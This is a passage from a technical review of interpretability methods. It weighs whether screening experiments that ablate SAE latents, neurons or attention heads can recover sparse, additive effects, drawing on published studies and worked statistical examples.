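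Even a correctly estimated effect can leave out much of the mechanism. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling toward them, and survives because they duck. The hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an early feature can control a later feature that affects the final score, yet have no overall effect on it.

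Mueller found a practical case in Pythia-70M. Earlier researchers studying how the model continues numbered lists had found a latent that promotes the next item, but not how the model computed it. Mueller repeated their analysis with that latent's activity as the response instead of the model's answer, and found a chain from latents for particular numbers, through latents for sequences of numbers, to latents for increasing sequences. Similarly, a screening experiment could first find the latents that affect the answer, and a second experiment could then use the activity of one of them as the response.

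How to interpret a result also depends on the layer. Cho and colleagues found that removing latents that respond to a single word significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. In early layers, the removal affected the output by disrupting later layers, while in late layers it changed the output directly.

### Split concepts and shared units

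A dictionary may split one concept over several latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which can be split into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. In a related failure called absorption, the general latent remains but misses some cases. For instance, a latent for numbers may stop responding to dates once dates have their own latent. Removing the latent for numbers then leaves the model's handling of dates intact.

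The cause is SAE training, which discourages having many latents active at once. Representing a comma with one specific latent therefore incurs a smaller penalty than using a general latent and a specific one together. *C²R* (2026) proves for a case with two latents that the usual penalties favor splitting and absorption over the correct description when both rebuild the activation equally well. The problem may be worse in larger dictionaries, where supersaturated designs could also reduce the number of tests most. Shi and colleagues report a benchmark in which widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption for every type of SAE except one.

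Suppose that removing a whole concept would lower the score by 12 points, but the dictionary splits the concept across four latents that are active on different questions. Removing each latent alone then lowers the score by about 3 points. The experiment now has four active factors instead of one, and measuring effects a quarter of the size with the same relative precision takes 16 times as many runs. An experimenter who knows which latents belong together can treat them as a single factor and measure the full 12-point effect. Otherwise, the only remedies are many more runs or a better dictionary.

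The opposite problem is a unit that carries several concepts. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) calls an intervention "fat-hand" if it targets several causal variables at once. This can happen even without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two properties with orthogonal directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. If the first property is 4 and the second is 0, both neurons are 2.83. Zeroing one neuron lowers the reading for the first property to 2 and changes the second to −2.

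Every run that removes this neuron makes both changes, so their effects are completely aliased within a single factor. Adding runs cannot separate them, but switching different units might, such as latents whose directions match the properties. The choice of units also affects sparsity. If the later computation is linear, a property spread evenly over 1,000 neurons becomes 1,000 active factors, each with a thousandth of the effect.

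To detect whether an intervention changes more than its target, *Representation in large language models* (2025) suggests training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, and checking whether it still works after an intervention aimed at a different property. This covers only the properties the experimenter chooses to check, so another property could still be responsible for the effect.

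### Combinations the network never produces

If two latents are always active together on ordinary text, removing only one of them creates an activation the network never produces by itself. An orthogonal, balanced design removes exactly one of the two in half its runs. Making a design more orthogonal can therefore make the activations it tests less natural.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove a similar result for mixing coordinates from different inputs. Unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes, some mixture falls outside the region they fill. For example, if that region is a circle of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point 1.41r from the center. The paper also reports that three common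 interventions in real models, including simply replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, moved activations away from their usual distribution.

Such a shift is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but it may activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the network outside its normal range. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify which interventions had produced the expected answer through them.

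Discarding runs whose activations were far from natural ones did not filter out the misleading interventions. On a pronoun-choice task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying these interventions, where 0.5 is chance, so the misleading ones were, if anything, closer to natural activations. A better test restricted later neurons to their normal ranges and measured how much of the answer disappeared. It scored at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

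Nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary networks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the figure was about 30 per cent for one search method on a grammar task when the search had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These interventions changed one activation at one position, so the low figures may not hold when a run removes dozens of features throughout a network.

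Careful experimental design can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Removing fewer features per run should keep activations closer to normal, and the experimenter can repeat important runs with later neurons restricted to their usual ranges. But if two features always occur together, their separate effects appear only in states that the network does not normally reach.

### Latents that share a massive activation

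Some transformers produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions, so a single direction can account for most of the variance in a layer. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured this share at 70 to 99.9 per cent in the middle layers of ten models. They trained several SAEs on each model from different random seeds and ranked the latents by how much zeroing each one increased the model's prediction error.

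In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second SAE, meaning no direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Among 50 latents chosen at random, about 27 had no match. The latents that a screening experiment would be most likely to select were therefore less reproducible than random ones.

This happens because an SAE can rebuild the dominant direction in many ways. Suppose the activation is (200, 0), with the dominant direction first. One latent can supply all of it, or two can contribute (100, 20) and (100, −20), so that their second coordinates cancel. Removing either of the two leaves the other's second coordinate uncancelled, which gives the activation a sideways component of size 20. To check whether this causes the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top latent's contribution in four models. This reproduced 88 to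 100 per cent of the average damage.

Even a perfect design would rank these latents first, because they do have large effects in that dictionary. The remedy is to change the list of factors. Delisle and Tan excluded latents whose squared cosine with the dominant direction was at least 0.01, which removed between 0.7 and 3.9 per cent of those in use. After that, 77.5 to 96 per cent of the top 50 latents had a match in another SAE. In the affected models, training the SAE with the dominant direction removed raised the share of matches from between 4 and 39.5 per cent to between 73 and 99.5 per cent.

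This correction also makes screening harder. In GPT-2, the average effect of the top 50 latents fell by a factor of seven after the exclusion, so measuring these effects with the same relative precision would take roughly 55 times as many runs.

Not every dictionary has this problem. In two Gemma models, where the dominant direction was weaker, 87 and 92 per cent of the top latents already had a match. An older type of SAE that penalizes the size of each latent's activation reached 95 to 100 per cent in every model tested. Using nonzero replacement values instead of zeros is not a dependable fix, because it gave 83 per cent in GPT-2 but only 27.5 per cent in Pythia-1.4B.

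### The same removal in another dictionary

Two latents with similar directions may be active on different inputs, so removing one may not have the same effect as removing the other. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, paired each sampled latent with its closest counterpart in the other SAEs, and removed the two latents separately. A pair passed if the difference between the two resulting changes in the model's output was at most half the size of the first change.

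| Setting | Pairs that passed, out of 2,560 | Latents that passed in all four other SAEs, out of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

The passes are not coincidences, since no pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. But in the first setting, most removals had no close equivalent in another SAE, so it is hard to treat their effects as facts about the model itself. Splitting does not explain the failures. In the last setting, replacing the single match with up to eight latents raised the total only from 1,790 to 1,795, and using a weighted combination of all the latents raised it to 1,852.

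These are vision models, and nobody appears to have run the same test on language models. But Cho and colleagues found that the result of a removal in language models depends on the type of SAE. With the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the word that a latent responds to recovered to within a factor of two of its original rank in 96 to 98 per cent of cases.

Repeating runs with one SAE cannot reveal this problem, because every run uses the same dictionary. The experimenter has to train a second SAE and find out which latents carry over. Li found a cheap way to do this, by comparing what two matched latents add to the activations at the layer being edited. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the first latent's, is

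1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ measures how closely their activity agrees across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two equally strong latents with c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.9 get 0.29, just above the cutoff of 0.25, so the rule predicts that they will fail. It was wrong for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs in each setting on the first test images, and it doesn't require running the later layers. An experimenter could apply it before the screening experiment and test only the latents that carry over.

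## Whether a few features carry most of the effect

A supersaturated design relies on a few features having most of the effect. Most SAE latents are zero on any given input, which limits how many can matter on one prompt. The effect could still be spread evenly across the active latents, and many latents could matter over a whole task.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats sparse activity and sparse effects separately. The method uses one SAE before an MLP block and another after it, and computes the Jacobian, a table of how strongly a small change in each input latent alters each output latent. If k latents are active on each side, at most k² entries are nonzero. Training the SAEs to also shrink those entries left far fewer large ones than ordinary training did, so sparse activity alone does not make effects as sparse as they could be.

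A latent's selectivity also does not show how much it matters. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compares ten latents that each respond to a particular name. The three most selective latents, which respond to Sid, Eve and Adam, had the three smallest ablation effects, and the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With only ten latents, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence that more selective latents matter less.

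### One prompt or a whole task

Suppose exactly five latents matter on each of 100 prompts. If the same five matter every time, the task has five active factors. If no latent matters on more than one prompt, the task has 500, each with a hundredth as much effect on the average score.

Li and Subramani measured how often the same units recur across prompts, using five models and six tasks. They scored every unit on each of 1,000 prompts with a gradient-based method and listed the top 10 per cent for each prompt. They then calculated the share of a typical list made up of units that appear on at least half of the lists. The median was 88.6 per cent for attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9 per cent for neurons. SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B were only slightly more consistent than neurons.

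A core of neurons still recurs across prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, each prompt's list holds 10 per cent of the neurons, or about 24,000, and about 930 of those (3.9 per cent) are recurring neurons. Since each recurring neuron is on at least half the lists, there are at most about 1,900 of them, or 0.8 per cent of all the neurons. On most tasks, removing the recurring neurons did much more damage than removing a random set of the same size. An experiment that averages over the prompts in such a task would therefore involve perhaps one or two thousand active neurons, plus a much larger number that matter only on some prompts and so have small average effects.

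The effect of a single latent also varies between prompts. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores of the possible next words changed. Few latents changed the scores in one consistent direction. Latents tied to fixed information, such as facts, had more structured effects than those involved in context-dependent operations.

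If removing a latent raises the score on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, its main effect is zero even though it matters on every prompt. An experimenter can check for this by saving the score for each prompt in every run, then repeating the analysis for different groups of prompts. This needs no extra runs, although each group's average score is noisier than the overall average.

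### Five heads out of 1,024

Bair and colleagues looked for sparse effects over whole tasks. In each run they set randomly chosen attention heads to zero and scored the model, usually on 100 questions. They then fitted the Lasso to the scores and took the five heads with the most negative coefficients. They kept the penalty small because a larger one set most or all coefficients to zero. The method therefore ranks the heads but doesn't estimate how many matter.

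Their main example is Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. They used 100 runs, each with about 20 of the 1,024 heads (2 per cent) removed. Removing the top five heads lowered accuracy on the full benchmark from 78.5 per cent by an average of 40.6 points over three repetitions. The average score on four general benchmarks fell by only 1.0 point. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8.

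The next table compares one result from each of four ways to find five heads.

| Search method | Runs | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 | 1.3 |
| One head at a time | 1,024 | 47.9 | 2.4 |
| Random removal, each head equally often | 100 | 48.4 | 1.1 |
| Random removal, each head independently | 200 | 39.5 | 1.9 |

The loss of 48.4 points from 100 runs was a lucky result. The average loss was 40.6 points, and in a separate comparison with ProxySPEX it was 34.1. With 300 runs the average rose to 52.4 points, which is between the results of the two exhaustive searches. That is still less than a third of the number of runs needed to remove each head once.

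These counts exclude tuning runs. For each model and task, Bair and colleagues tried several removal rates and numbers of runs, and kept the combination that produced the five top heads whose removal hurt performance most on the same questions. Their recommended starting grid has three values of each and takes 1,800 runs in total. That is more than one-at-a-time removal takes, so the method saves runs only if the experimenter can reuse settings from a similar model or task.

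The effects were much sparser for some tasks than for others, as these results for Llama-3.1-8B show.

| Task | Intact score | Loss without top head | Loss without top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing swear words on request | 100 | 81.8 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 28.1 | 48.4 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | 18.6 | 34.5 |
| Writing code | 58.4 | 1.4 | 16.0 |
| Hazardous knowledge of biology | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

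One head accounts for nearly all of the loss on swearing, although that test has only 12 prompts. On hazardous knowledge, none of the search methods, not even the greedy search, found heads that did much damage. An experimenter who finds sparse effects on one task can't assume that a new task will have them too.

In the other five models, removing the top five heads lowered GSM8K scores by between 22.8 and 60.5 points. Bair and colleagues conclude that abilities tend to be concentrated in fewer heads in larger models, but the math results for the Llama models don't clearly support this. Scores fell by 69 per cent in the smallest Llama model, 62 per cent in the next and 52 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Five heads are also a larger share of the heads in a smaller model, which may explain some of the difference.

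### Whether the method finds the right heads

Bair and colleagues also compared their method's top five heads for GSM8K with the top five from one-at-a-time removal, which is slower. With 100 runs, their method found a third of the heads in the removal top five on average (a recall of 0.33), and with 300 runs it found just over half (0.53). Five heads picked at random would have a recall of about 0.005, so the method does much better than chance, but it still misses many of the heads that one-at-a-time removal finds.

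They reply that only two of the five heads, L16H21 (layer 16, head 21) and L15H13, matter much. Removing just these two causes a 35-point drop. Both exhaustive searches rank them first and second, and an earlier study of arithmetic found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The exhaustive searches share only three of their top five heads, so low agreement about the rest is to be expected.

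The reply is convincing for those two heads but understates the effect of the others. L13H18 is in the top five for three of the four search methods. In the table's 100-run result, it came fifth, and removing it after the other four caused a further drop of 8.8 points. The method also often failed to place both leading heads in its top two, which contained an average of one of them with 100 runs and 1.3 with 300. A head that misses the top two may still be in the top five, as L16H21 was when it came fourth.

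Some of these errors probably come from the design. With 100 runs and a removal rate of 2 per cent, each head is missing from only two runs. There are 4,950 ways to choose two runs out of 100, so if the choice is random, about 106 pairs of heads will be missing from exactly the same two. No analysis can separate the effects of the two heads in such a pair. Each head has about a 19 per cent chance of sharing its two runs with at least one other. At the same removal rate, 300 runs would leave each head out six times, and almost no two heads would be missing from exactly the same runs.

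Low agreement can also mean that removing different sets of heads does equal damage. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, studied how five language models copy a domain name or IP address from their prompt. They searched for the responsible heads first by removing each head on its own, then by adding heads one by one to a group that they removed together. In every model the two searches had only three to five heads out of 20 in common, yet removing either set did about the same damage. If heads overlap in function like this, a screening experiment may have no single short list to recover.

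After further checks that the heads were specific to this task, Kadir and colleagues kept between one and nine heads per model, out of 128 to 1,152 candidates. This is the number of heads that passed their checks, not the number that affect the answer. A simple classifier that used only the kept heads detected whether the model was retrieving such a record with at least 99.5 per cent accuracy.

### Heads that matter to every task

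In Llama-3.1-8B, the two universal heads in the second layer affect math far more than the five math heads do. Bair and colleagues found universal heads in five of their six models, always in the first two layers. They left these heads out of the top five, which makes sense for finding heads specific to math, but the sparsity they report therefore applies only to the effects of the remaining heads.

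Even at a removal rate of 2 per cent, with each head missing from two of the 100 runs, the two universal heads can spoil up to four runs. About 80 other heads are also missing from those runs, and most of them are then missing from only one useful run.

MLP blocks may do more of this general-purpose work than heads do. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that were important for all six of their tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. The other three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, as does one of the universal heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Across the five models, removing the heads and MLP blocks that recur in one task damaged that task only 0.7 points more than removing those that recur in another task. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. An experiment on heads and MLP blocks may therefore find few active factors and still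 reveal little about a particular task.

A head can also seem specific to one task because the comparison tasks are too different from it. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing one head lowered scores to about chance on both hazardous knowledge and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but hardly changed scores on most other tests. Bair and colleagues suggest that this head helps the model answer multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject. Without the MMLU result, the head would have seemed specific to hazardous knowledge.

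### Quirke's check with random sets of heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested three models on six tasks, including arithmetic, dates and clock times, with 25 short prompts per task. The response was the log-probability of the correct answer. Quirke removed heads one at a time and ranked them by selectivity, which is the drop in log-probability on the target task minus the largest drop on any other task. In 13 of the 18 model-task pairs, the top five heads were clearly selective.

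Quirke then checked these results by removing random sets of heads, 32 at a time in 256 runs and eight at a time in another 1,024 runs. In a model with 1,024 heads, both approaches remove each head in eight runs on average. Removing eight at a time reduces interference from the other missing heads but takes as many runs as testing each head separately.

Quirke analyzed the runs with orthogonal matching pursuit. This method picks the factor most strongly correlated with the fitted model's residuals, refits the model with that factor included, and repeats. Quirke stopped at 20 heads for each task. Anscombe did nearly the same thing by hand with plots in 1959.

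The random sets only partly confirmed the earlier ranking. They recovered the leading head for arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B and for digit properties, such as odd or even, in Llama-3-8B, but not all of the top-five sets. The losses from removing heads one at a time, in units of log-probability, suggest why. The last column gives the loss from removing all five together.

| Model and task | Largest single loss | Other four heads | All five together |
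|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.258 | 0.013 to 0.049 | 0.364 |
| Llama, digit properties | 0.177 | 0.095 to 0.137 | 0.545 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.042 | 0.032 to 0.040 | 0.166 |

In Qwen, one head accounts for 71 per cent of the joint loss on arithmetic, while in Llama none of the five arithmetic heads stands out. Quirke found the selected sets unusual compared with random ones in every case he audited, so the ranking is not arbitrary. But several of the Llama and Mistral distributions were "broad-tailed", with many heads that each had a mild effect.

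This seems to conflict with the two strong math heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Quirke's Llama model. The way Quirke ranked the heads may explain the difference. L16H21 is first on his list for clock times. L15H13 is on his list for dates, where removing it reduces performance by 0.787, but its selectivity is only 0.064, so removing it must reduce performance on some other task by about 0.72. If these labels refer to the same heads in both models, the heads probably work with numbers in general. They look specific to math when the comparison is with general knowledge and reading, but not when it includes dates and times.

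### How many latents or neurons a behavior needs

Most evidence about latents and neurons comes from gradients, because there are too many of them to remove one by one. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B choose between verb forms such as "has" and "have". They scored every latent with a gradient-based estimate of its effect, kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced all the others with their average values. They then calculated the faithfulness of the part they kept,

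(m(C) − m(∅))/(m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is the model's average preference for the correct verb form, C is the part they kept, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means C does as well as the whole model.

About 100 units in Pythia and 500 in Gemma explained most of the behavior. With neurons, explaining half of it took about 1,500 units in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Removing a few of the top latents eliminated the models' ability to choose the right form, while achieving the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

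These counts need some qualification. A latent that matters at three positions in a sentence counts as three units. Some units are whole vectors rather than latents. They contain the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild, and removing them from the residual stream severely disrupts the model. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of the model intact when they measured faithfulness.

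The large gap between latents and neurons depends on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of the MLP block's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the values inside the block, just after its nonlinear step, and needed about a hundredth as many units. When they also used a better gradient method, about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness on the same verb task, which is about as sparse as the SAE latents they tested. "Neuron" in this report also means one of these inner values, so a screening experiment on neurons doesn't necessarily have 50,000 active factors.

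Choosing a verb form is a narrow task, and the sentences follow fixed templates. A single prompt can involve just as many neurons. When Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5 per cent of the total score of the model's top five answers. They said a comprehensive set of neurons was still too large for a person to interpret easily.

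Small sets of latents can also control a specific part of a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed 55 latents in Pythia that they judged irrelevant to profession. The share of the classifier's answers that matched gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, where 50 is chance. Removing 55 random latents had no effect.

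A few latents may still miss a good deal of the effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares removing a direction from a model's activations with removing a few latents related to it. Removing the direction changed the model's behavior on 18.1 per cent of statements. Removing 16 of the 16,384 latents changed it on 12.1 per cent, or two-thirds as many, while removing 16 random latents changed it on 0.7 per cent. The researchers chose the 16 latents by combining their gradients with how closely they matched the direction. Removing the 16 that matched most closely changed the behavior on only 6.8 per cent of statements.

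All these counts depend on gradient scores, and different gradient methods select different units. Li and Subramani used two methods on the same prompts and found that their scores for heads and MLP blocks had a correlation of only 0.36. The sets the two methods selected for the same task shared 23 per cent of their combined members, whereas the sets one of the methods selected for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. Removing a selected set shows whether it matters, but not whether another set of the same size would matter as much.

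*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses sparse regression to find connections between latents, because intervening on each latent would take too much computation. This method assumes sparsity rather than testing it. None of these studies estimated the effects of latents by removing random sets of them, which would directly test whether a supersaturated design could work.

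### What a long tail does to recovery

Even when a few features have large effects, many others may have small ones. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports the effects of 300 latents from each of nine Gemma Scope dictionaries. Depending on the dictionary, the top 15 latents (5 per cent) accounted for 36 to 73 per cent of the total effect, and the other 285 accounted for the remaining 27 to 64 per cent. The largest effect was 33 to 464 times the median.

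A small pilot study can't reliably measure how concentrated the effects are. They can look extremely concentrated or only moderately so, depending on whether the sample happens to include one latent with a very large effect. In one sample of 240 latents, leaving out the largest effect reduced a measure of spread from 42.1 to 7.2.

In a screening experiment, the small effects act as noise. Suppose that effects add up, that removing feature j lowers the score by eⱼ, and that each feature is missing from a run with probability q, independently of the others. The features in the tail then add

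q(1 − q) Σ eⱼ²

to the variance of the score, where the sum runs over the tail. The variance of an estimated effect is the variance of the score divided by Nq(1 − q), as before, so the tail contributes Σeⱼ²/N to it. The removal rate cancels out, and the number of questions doesn't appear at all. Only more runs can reduce this noise, unless the analysis can estimate the small effects too.

Suppose that removing any one of 1,000 heads lowers the score by half a point when a few others are missing. Together, these small effects add a standard error of 1.6 points to every estimate with 100 runs, and 0.9 points with 300. To keep false positives rare among that many heads, an estimate has to be about four standard errors from zero, which is 6.3 points with 100 runs and 3.7 with 300, even with unlimited questions. With 100 runs, a 28-point effect would be easy to find, but a 5-point effect would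 not. This is roughly the pattern in the GSM8K results, where the leading heads are fairly stable and the rest change from one search to the next.

Removing the same number of features in every run, as Quirke did, reduces the problem. The part of the small effects that is common to all features then lowers every score equally, so only the differences between those effects add noise. In this example the small effects are all equal, so the noise would disappear. However, as with other designs of this kind, the data then determine the effects only relative to one another.

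A tail of small effects can make up most of the total effect and still do little to hide the large ones, because the noise depends on the squares of the effects. Suppose 1,000 latents have effects that add up to 100 points, with 50 of them sharing 36 points equally and the other 950 sharing the remaining 64 equally. Each of the 50 then has an effect of 0.72 points, and each of the others has an effect of about 0.07. The tail has 64 per cent of the total effect but only 14 per cent of the sum of squares. With enough runs, an experimenter could find the 50 latents with the largest effects and still have explained only 36 per cent of the total.

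If the effects decline smoothly, there is no natural place to divide active features from inactive ones. Of Quirke's top five arithmetic heads in Llama, three would count as active with a cutoff of 0.035, and all five would with a cutoff of 0.03. The number of active features therefore depends partly on the choice of cutoff, and features near the cutoff will move on and off the list when the experiment is repeated. The theory of exact recovery assumes that inactive effects are zero, so it has little bearing on such cases.

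Two more runs can show how much a short list leaves out. In one, the experimenter removes only the listed features from the intact network, and in the other, everything except them. Removing the top heads that Bair and colleagues found causes large losses, but a model that keeps only those heads performs poorly. Such a list contains some of the features needed for the task but omits many others.

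## Whether the effects of features add up

The main-effects model leaves out interactions, so any that exist end up in the estimated main effects or in the error term. For least squares, Woods and Lewis give the exact bias. Let H contain the columns of the effects in the fitted model and H̃ the columns of the effects left out, with true coefficients β and β̃. The expected estimates are

β + Aβ̃, where A = (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀH̃.

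Each entry of A, the alias matrix, is the share of one omitted coefficient that is added to one estimate. The experimenter determines A by choosing the runs, because an interaction's column is the product of the two features' columns, but can't control the sizes of the interactions, β̃.

In the 12-run Plackett-Burman design for 11 factors, each estimated main effect includes plus or minus one third of each of the 45 two-factor interactions among the other ten factors. A regular design for the same factors needs 16 runs and adds at most four interactions to each estimate, but at full size. A single large interaction therefore biases nine estimates by a third of its size in the 12-run design, and at most one estimate by its full size in the 16-run design.

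With a supersaturated design, the formula applies only when the analyst refits a short list of selected features. The omitted effects then include the main effects of the unselected features and all the interactions. A set of 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairwise interactions.

### A pair of features with no main effects

The six-run design for ten features shows how bad this can get. Suppose that only features 1 and 2 affect the score, which is

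y = 60 + 6x₁x₂.

The score is 66 if both features are present or both are removed, and 54 if only one is removed. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12 points when feature 2 is present and raises it by 12 when feature 2 is removed, so the main effect of feature 1 is zero. The same is true of feature 2.

The six runs score 66, 66, 54, 54, 66 and 66. The difference in means is zero for features 1 and 2, 8 points for features 9 and 10, and −8 points for features 5 and 7. A main-effects model with effects of 4 points for features 9 and 10 and −4 points for features 5 and 7 fits all six scores exactly. It also has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients of any exact fit, so the method from compressed sensing would select those four features. None of them does anything, but the experimenter could not tell this from the residuals, which are all zero.

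Main-effects screening therefore relies on strong effect heredity, the assumption that important interactions involve only factors with large main effects. If this holds, interactions still distort the estimates, but every important feature has a main effect to detect, and later runs can measure interactions among the shortlisted features. Otherwise, screening may miss some important features. Woods and Lewis cite evidence, mainly from industrial experiments, that the assumption sometimes fails.

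Exact cancellation like this is unlikely in a network, and it holds only when the experimenter removes half the features. At a removal rate of 1/32, features 1 and 2 would each have a main effect of 11.25 points. Partial cancellation is easier to imagine. It could occur between the SAE latents described earlier whose sideways contributions cancel, because removing either one causes a sideways shift that removing both avoids.

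*ProxySPEX* measured something close to heredity in language and image models, although its factors were parts of the input, such as words and image patches, not internal features. For each of the strongest effects, it dropped one factor at a time and checked whether the smaller effect that remained was also among the strongest. This was true more than 80 per cent of the time, in 20 examples from each of two tasks. The method that produced the list of strongest effects does not assume heredity, so the test is not circular. But a main effect passes automatically whenever the constant term is on the list, which raises the average. A stricter measure, which requires every smaller effect within an interaction to be on the list, fell somewhat as the list grew, though *ProxySPEX* still counts it as support for heredity.

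### The additivity residual

Ma and colleagues directly measured how well the effects of SAE latents add up. The score varies depending on which random set of latents is removed, and their additivity residual is the share of this variance that the best main-effects model does not explain. It is 0 if the effects add up exactly and 1 if the main effects explain none of the variance.

They proved that this residual has a simple meaning when the experimenter removes each latent independently. At a removal rate of one half, with levels coded +1 and −1, the variance of the score is the sum of the squares of all the coefficients except the constant. The additivity residual is the part of that sum that comes from interactions. For the invented pair of heads from the first section, the main-effect coefficients are 10.25 and 9.75 and the interaction coefficient is −9.25, so the residual is

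9.25²/(10.25² + 9.75² + 9.25²) = 0.30.

Their main experiments covered three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviors, such as copying a name or choosing the right verb form. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and one position, and ran the model 384 times, each time with a random subset of those latents in place. The response was the score of the correct word or its lead over an alternative. They fitted the main-effects model to 256 of the runs and tested it on the other 128. The median residual over 1,000 prompts ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across the 18 combinations of model and behavior, so main effects explained more than 90 per cent of the variance for a typical prompt.

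Part of this could be because the later layers respond almost linearly to any small change. To check, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them. Each set of mixtures spans the same space and adds up to the same total as the original contributions, and random subsets of it produce activations with the same average and spread. The residual was lower for the original latents than for the mixtures in all 18 comparisons. The gap was large for Mistral's choice of verb form (0.022 against 0.120) but tiny for its comparisons of numbers (0.065 against 0.066).

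A plausible explanation is that later neurons often respond to one latent at a time. Each latent has only two levels in the experiment, so such a neuron cannot create an interaction between latents, however nonlinear it is. Mixing the latents spreads each one over all 16 factors, so the same neuron responds to many factors jointly.

These small residuals come from favorable conditions. In the earliest layers that Ma and colleagues tested in the three models, the residuals were between 0.11 and 0.32. They were lower in late layers in eight of nine comparisons. The mixtures showed the same decline in eight of nine comparisons, so the residuals fell partly because less computation remains after a late layer. The residual also grew with the number of latents. In Gemma-3 1B, going from six latents to 20 raised it from 0.046 to 0.087 when the task was comparing numbers, and from 0.021 to 0.032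 when the task was copying a name. A screening experiment would remove dozens or hundreds of latents at once, and these results do not show how far the residual would keep rising.

The residual was much larger when they combined steering directions, vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. They took 16 published directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations. For each combination, they measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The residual was 0.64, and by subject it ranged from 0.22 for engineering to 0.92 for chemistry.

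The figure does not apply directly to ablation, because steering adds something to the network and ablation removes something. In two other ways, though, the steering experiment is more like a realistic screening experiment than the 18 single-prompt comparisons are, because it changed many layers at once and measured accuracy on a benchmark.

None of these experiments was supersaturated, because Ma and colleagues fitted a main-effects model with 17 coefficients to 256 runs for the latents and 512 for the steering directions. Recovering effects from a supersaturated design requires that the effects add up. Ma and colleagues tested whether they do, but did not test recovery from such a design.

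### What the residual costs in 100 runs

The additivity residual, R, determines how much noise the interactions add. If the responses are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 and the experimenter removes each feature independently with probability one half, the interactions have a total variance of R and no systematic correlation with any one feature's column. Over n runs, they therefore add an error with a standard deviation of about √(R/n) to each estimated coefficient.

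A feature that accounts for 1 per cent of the variance has a coefficient of 0.10 in these units. With 100 runs, the interaction noise is about 0.02 if R is 0.05, so the coefficient is about four and a half times the noise. If R is 0.64, the noise is about 0.08 and the coefficient is barely larger.

As before, an estimate should be about four standard errors from zero to stand out among a thousand candidates. With 100 runs and R = 0.64, the coefficient would have to be 0.32, so the feature would have to account for 10 per cent of the variance. Detecting the 1 per cent feature would take about 80 runs if R is 0.05 and 1,024 if R is 0.64. Removing every head in Llama-3.1-8B individually would take about as many runs as the second case.

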